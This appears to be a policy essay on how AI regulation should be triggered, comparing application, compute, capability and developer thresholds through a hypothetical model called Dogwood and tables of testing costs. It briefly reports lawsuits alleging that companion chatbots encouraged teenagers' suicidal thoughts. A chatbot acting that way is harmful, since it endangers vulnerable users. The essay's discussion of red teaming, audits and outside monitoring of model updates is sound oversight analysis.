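Lawsuits also put pressure on developers. Curl and Rozenshtein explain in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that California's AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted on its own. A developer that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to test for hacking ability after every update, whatever the product rules require. But Curl and Rozenshtein add that courts will struggle to establish causation when several companies are involved, and that liability deters less when the damage exceeds what the defendant could pay.

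Incident reports and lawsuits don't require measuring capabilities. They work best for harms that people can see and trace to a product, and product rules already handle many of those. The argument against product triggers is therefore strongest for abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal and that the company has no commercial reason to measure. Hacking is an example, at least for a developer selling an office chatbot.

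### The case for regulating applications

A mother sued Character.AI, a company that makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Courts still have to weigh such claims, but the alleged harm requires no frontier ability, only a chatbot that can hold a convincing conversation and responds badly to despair. A hacking test wouldn't detect that danger, and a compute threshold could leave out a small companion model. California's companion law addresses the danger directly by requiring a protocol for suicidal users.

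The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the malicious page behind the link, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The outside defences they suggest include software that scans emails and blocks dangerous sites.

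The same reasoning applies to fake product reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission banned them without pursuing the companies whose models can write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* defends that choice, because a model can hardly tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with a review.

Some defenders worry more about who could afford to comply. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares a model's creator to the developer of a web browser or a calculator. Howard argues that if the creators of general tools were liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could make them. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z also predicts that rules on development would favour large companies. a16z invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on them, but the concern is reasonable, since a start-up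 has fewer people to do the paperwork.

Application rules can also be precise. A regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check it against real patients' results. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the agencies for medicines, road safety and securities already have staff and testing methods for this work. They also note that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. An official can open a companion app and check within hours whether it reminds children to take a break, but nobody outside a company can check so easily whether it ran a serious hacking test.

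### Where that defence stops

Rules about use can cover much more than their supporters expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill considered until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Zvi Mowshowitz has objected that regulating use means checking everyone's use of everything. Dean Ball quotes this objection in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and calls it a serious misunderstanding, but the Texas bill shows why the worry isn't absurd.

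The defence also depends on the claim, summarised in Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, that most harm comes from misuse and from existing harms made worse, and little comes from new abilities hidden in the models. That was easier to believe in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor cited their earlier finding that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Two years later, Mythos Preview prompted an executive order, and unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The 2024 finding may well have been correct for the models of the time, but findings about added risk go out of date when models improve, and an application rule gives nobody a reason to check them again.

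Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want that check. They recommend "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers, as an early warning of what the best models would let criminals do. Defenders would need to know if AI could carry out a whole attack, from researching a victim to hiding the traces. Narayanan and Kapoor would give the testing to outsiders, because developers don't want to find dangers they can't remove.

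These critics of model-level safety support the kind of testing that product rules lack. Unlike many supporters of model regulation, they would respond to the results mainly by strengthening defences outside the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. For hacking, the warning has to come from testing the model with good tools, whichever defences people then improve.

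### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that build the most advanced AI, which would avoid much of the argument about models and uses. Once a company spent more than $1 billion a year, their suggested threshold, the law would cover its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. But a failure elsewhere in a bank's business can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. In one of their AI examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each is fairly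 safe alone, but letting them work together may create a danger that separate tests would miss.

Their design also deals with the problem of defining a new model. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain. These duties would apply whether the company called the result a release, an update or a new system.

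Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of making dangerous capabilities the trigger, because a company could then stay outside the law by not looking for them. A spending trigger prevents this, but a company may still prefer not to find a result that it would have to disclose.

A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Small developers are a harder problem, because a spending threshold would miss most of the danger if many of them could build models that help with biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

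*The California Report* makes this objection using DeepSeek, which showed that a small firm can build a highly influential model. The report therefore advises against general thresholds based on the developer's size. Anthropic and OpenAI also looked small by some measures, such as their number of employees, while a huge company in another industry might be covered because it was trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI development would avoid covering that huge company, but it would still leave out a capable developer with a small budget.

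Open weights widen the gap. Even if the law covers the developer that published a model, the developer can't see or test what strangers do with their copies. *The California Report* suggests collecting information from the platforms that host models, since those platforms can count downloads and queries. That would help officials find a popular modified model, but not one that its maker keeps private.

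Under an entity-based scheme, a government agency could share regulation with a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind all frontier developers by law, and reports that officials in the US executive branch are considering the idea. The Cato Institute discusses a precedent, FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers and uses the industry's expertise. A self-regulatory organisation for AI could change its tests faster than a legislature could, but the companies would have an interest in keeping the tests easy. Lawfare proposes designing the organisation's governance, and its relationship with the government supervisor, to guard against this.

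### Matching the threshold to the purpose

*The California Report* sorts thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the cost of building a model, the model's performance, or its effects after release. It recommends starting with the purpose of the law. Lawmakers who want to spare start-ups can exempt small firms, while those who want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should measure that ability, much as US law limits lead in children's products by testing for it.

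By that principle, a law about hacking should use a hacking test, but it is hard to agree on one that regulators can trust. The report therefore allows training compute as an easy first filter, but advises against using it alone. Compute also used to give more warning than it does now. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that when most gains came from larger pre-training runs, regulators could prepare for the next models by watching who was buying chips.

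*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the threshold moves as the best models improve and nobody has to keep revising a number. But a model trained on biological data might be dangerous and still score poorly on general tests. The paper suggests that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover such models.

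An appendix to the same paper discusses how any threshold leads to expensive audits of some companies that pose little risk and light audits, or none, of some that pose a lot. Knowledgeable officials could reduce the unnecessary audits by granting quick exemptions. Inadequate audits are harder to correct, because a company outside the threshold has no reason to tell officials that it belongs inside.

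### One model, five events

Suppose a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI launches a public chatbot called Dogwood. The model behind it took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and finds nine of twenty planted software flaws. Another firm has built a hiring tool on the same model. Now imagine five separate events, with the first four starting from the model as it was at launch:

- **Update:** The developer trains the model further under the same name, and it finds sixteen flaws. The hiring tool receives the new version too.
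- **Budget:** The developer gives chatbot users ten times as much inference compute, and the model finds fifteen.
- **Scaffold:** A security firm builds software that lets the model run programs and try again, and it finds sixteen.
- **Discovery:** Users work out a way of prompting the unchanged model that finds fifteen.
- **Successor:** The developer trains a new model with 5 × 10^26 operations for its own staff only, and it finds eighteen.

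To keep the comparison fair, this section assumes that every rule uses the same thorough hacking test. The application rule requires it when a public chatbot launches or gains a new function. The deployment rule requires it before a firm sells a hiring tool, and after any change that affects the tool's compliance. The compute rule requires it when a model's training passes 10^26 operations. The capability rule covers any model that finds at least fifteen flaws. The developer rule, modelled on Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, requires companies that spend over $1 billion a year to test all their models every six months, and before any decision likely to bring a substantial gain.

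In the table, "applies" means that the rule covers the model but the event doesn't require a fresh test.

| Event | Application | Deployment category | Training compute | Capability | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Applies | Disputed | Applies | Applies once measured | Fresh test, if the developer expects a gain |
| Budget | Applies | Neither | Applies | Disputed | Fresh test, if the developer expects a gain |
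| Scaffold | Disputed | Neither | Applies | Disputed | Applies |
| Discovery | Applies | Neither | Applies | Applies once measured | Applies |
| Successor | Neither | Neither | Disputed | Applies once measured | Fresh test |

After the update, the hiring firm must retest its tool only if the new version affects the tool's compliance, and the firm could argue that better programming ability has nothing to do with ranking applicants. The application rule covers the scaffold if the security firm offers it to the public as a new chatbot, but not if only the firm's own staff use it. The successor's training is far above the compute threshold. California's law counts a model even if it is unreleased, but it is debatable whether the EU AI Act does.

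The results in the capability column depend on how the law defines the test. If Dogwood finds nine flaws with a normal budget and fifteen with a larger one, lawmakers have to decide which score counts. Testing with a small budget would miss what a determined attacker could do, while testing with a very large one and the best available tools would put many more models over the line. The capability rule also doesn't itself require a test, so the updated model could stay above the line for months without anyone knowing.

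The developer rule does best, largely because it requires testing every six months. Where the table has only "applies" in that column, the company still has to test within six months. A compute rule with the same schedule would do about as well for the first four events. So would a chatbot rule with a hacking test every six months, except perhaps for a scaffold that the security firm kept private. Lawmakers can decide when testing is required independently of which companies or models a rule covers.

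The results still depend on which developers and models the rules cover. If Dogwood's developer spent $200 million a year instead of $3 billion, every cell in the developer column would change to "neither", while the compute column would stay the same. If the model had taken a tenth as much computation to train, the first four compute cells would change to "neither".

### Combining the triggers

Each trigger misses some developers, so a law could use several and cover any developer that meets at least one. For example, it could cover anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold, spends more than a set amount on AI, or has a model that scores above a published threshold on a hacking test. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combined triggers of this sort. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop a capability-based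 definition that would change with the technology. A law with broad coverage would include more harmless companies, so it would need the quick exemptions that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes.

That paper also proposes timing checks to match how fast things change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Each major event, including training runs, post-training and serious incidents, would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor a model's everyday behaviour continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed, so a certificate for Dogwood's first version would not apply to the sixteen-flaw update.

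Outsiders could do some of the monitoring. A project called stampr-AI checks models through their APIs for changes in their fingerprints, which are patterns in behaviour that help tell one version from another. A changed fingerprint could reveal an update that the developer hadn't announced, though it wouldn't show that the model had become better at hacking. Officials could then ask for the test record.

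An opinion article in Fortune (2026) goes further and rejects one-time certification. It argues that regulators should evaluate AI continuously in real use, much as they supervise drivers and doctors, because nobody can predict what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. This is a strong argument against relying on one test before launch, but testers would still have to look for abilities that Dogwood's users rarely bring out.

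Incident reports would come last, to catch gains that every test had missed. Application rules would also stay in place, because none of these checks would show whether a companion chatbot was safe for a lonely teenager. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan argue that neither a general law nor a set of separate rules is enough on its own. Separate rules need shared tools to avoid becoming an expensive patchwork, and one such tool could be a common register of model updates. The regulator of companion chatbots and the testers who check models for hacking ability could then learn of an update from the same notice.

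### Missed gains and needless tests

To compare the triggers, suppose a developer makes 40 changes to its models in a year, and two of them seriously improve the models' hacking ability. Only one of the 40 is a new kind of product, and it brings no such gain. Suppose also that a full assessment takes a team 20 working days, the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

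A quick automatic test takes half a day. It flags five changes for a full assessment, including one of the two serious gains. The company also runs a full assessment every six months, and one of those finds the other gain.

| When the company tests | Full assessments | Team days | Serious gains found | Full assessments that find no serious gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of product only | 1 | 20 | None | 1 |
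| Full assessment before every change | 40 | 800 | Both, before release | 38 |
| Quick test of every change, full assessment when flagged and every six months | 7 | 160 | One before release, one up to six months late | 5 |

The combined design takes a fifth as much work as assessing everything, but users may have an improved model for months before anybody knows it has improved. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the ability. At the pace AISI measured in early 2026, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks would more than double in six months, so a regulator could reasonably ask for full hacking assessments every quarter. That would add two assessments and 40 team days, and cut the longest delay to three months.

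The quick test matters most, because a weak one could miss both gains and leave the company with only the calendar trigger. A larger token budget for the test would be fairly cheap, but skilled testers and tasks hard enough for the best models are much scarcer.

Because of that scarcity, needless tests do more than cost the companies money. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups might abandon products if they couldn't manage even a basic audit, and that a threshold which creates too much demand could encourage auditors to produce a lot of poor work. A regulator that ordered a full assessment of all 40 changes might therefore get 40 hurried ones, and the one for the sixteen-flaw update might miss the gain.
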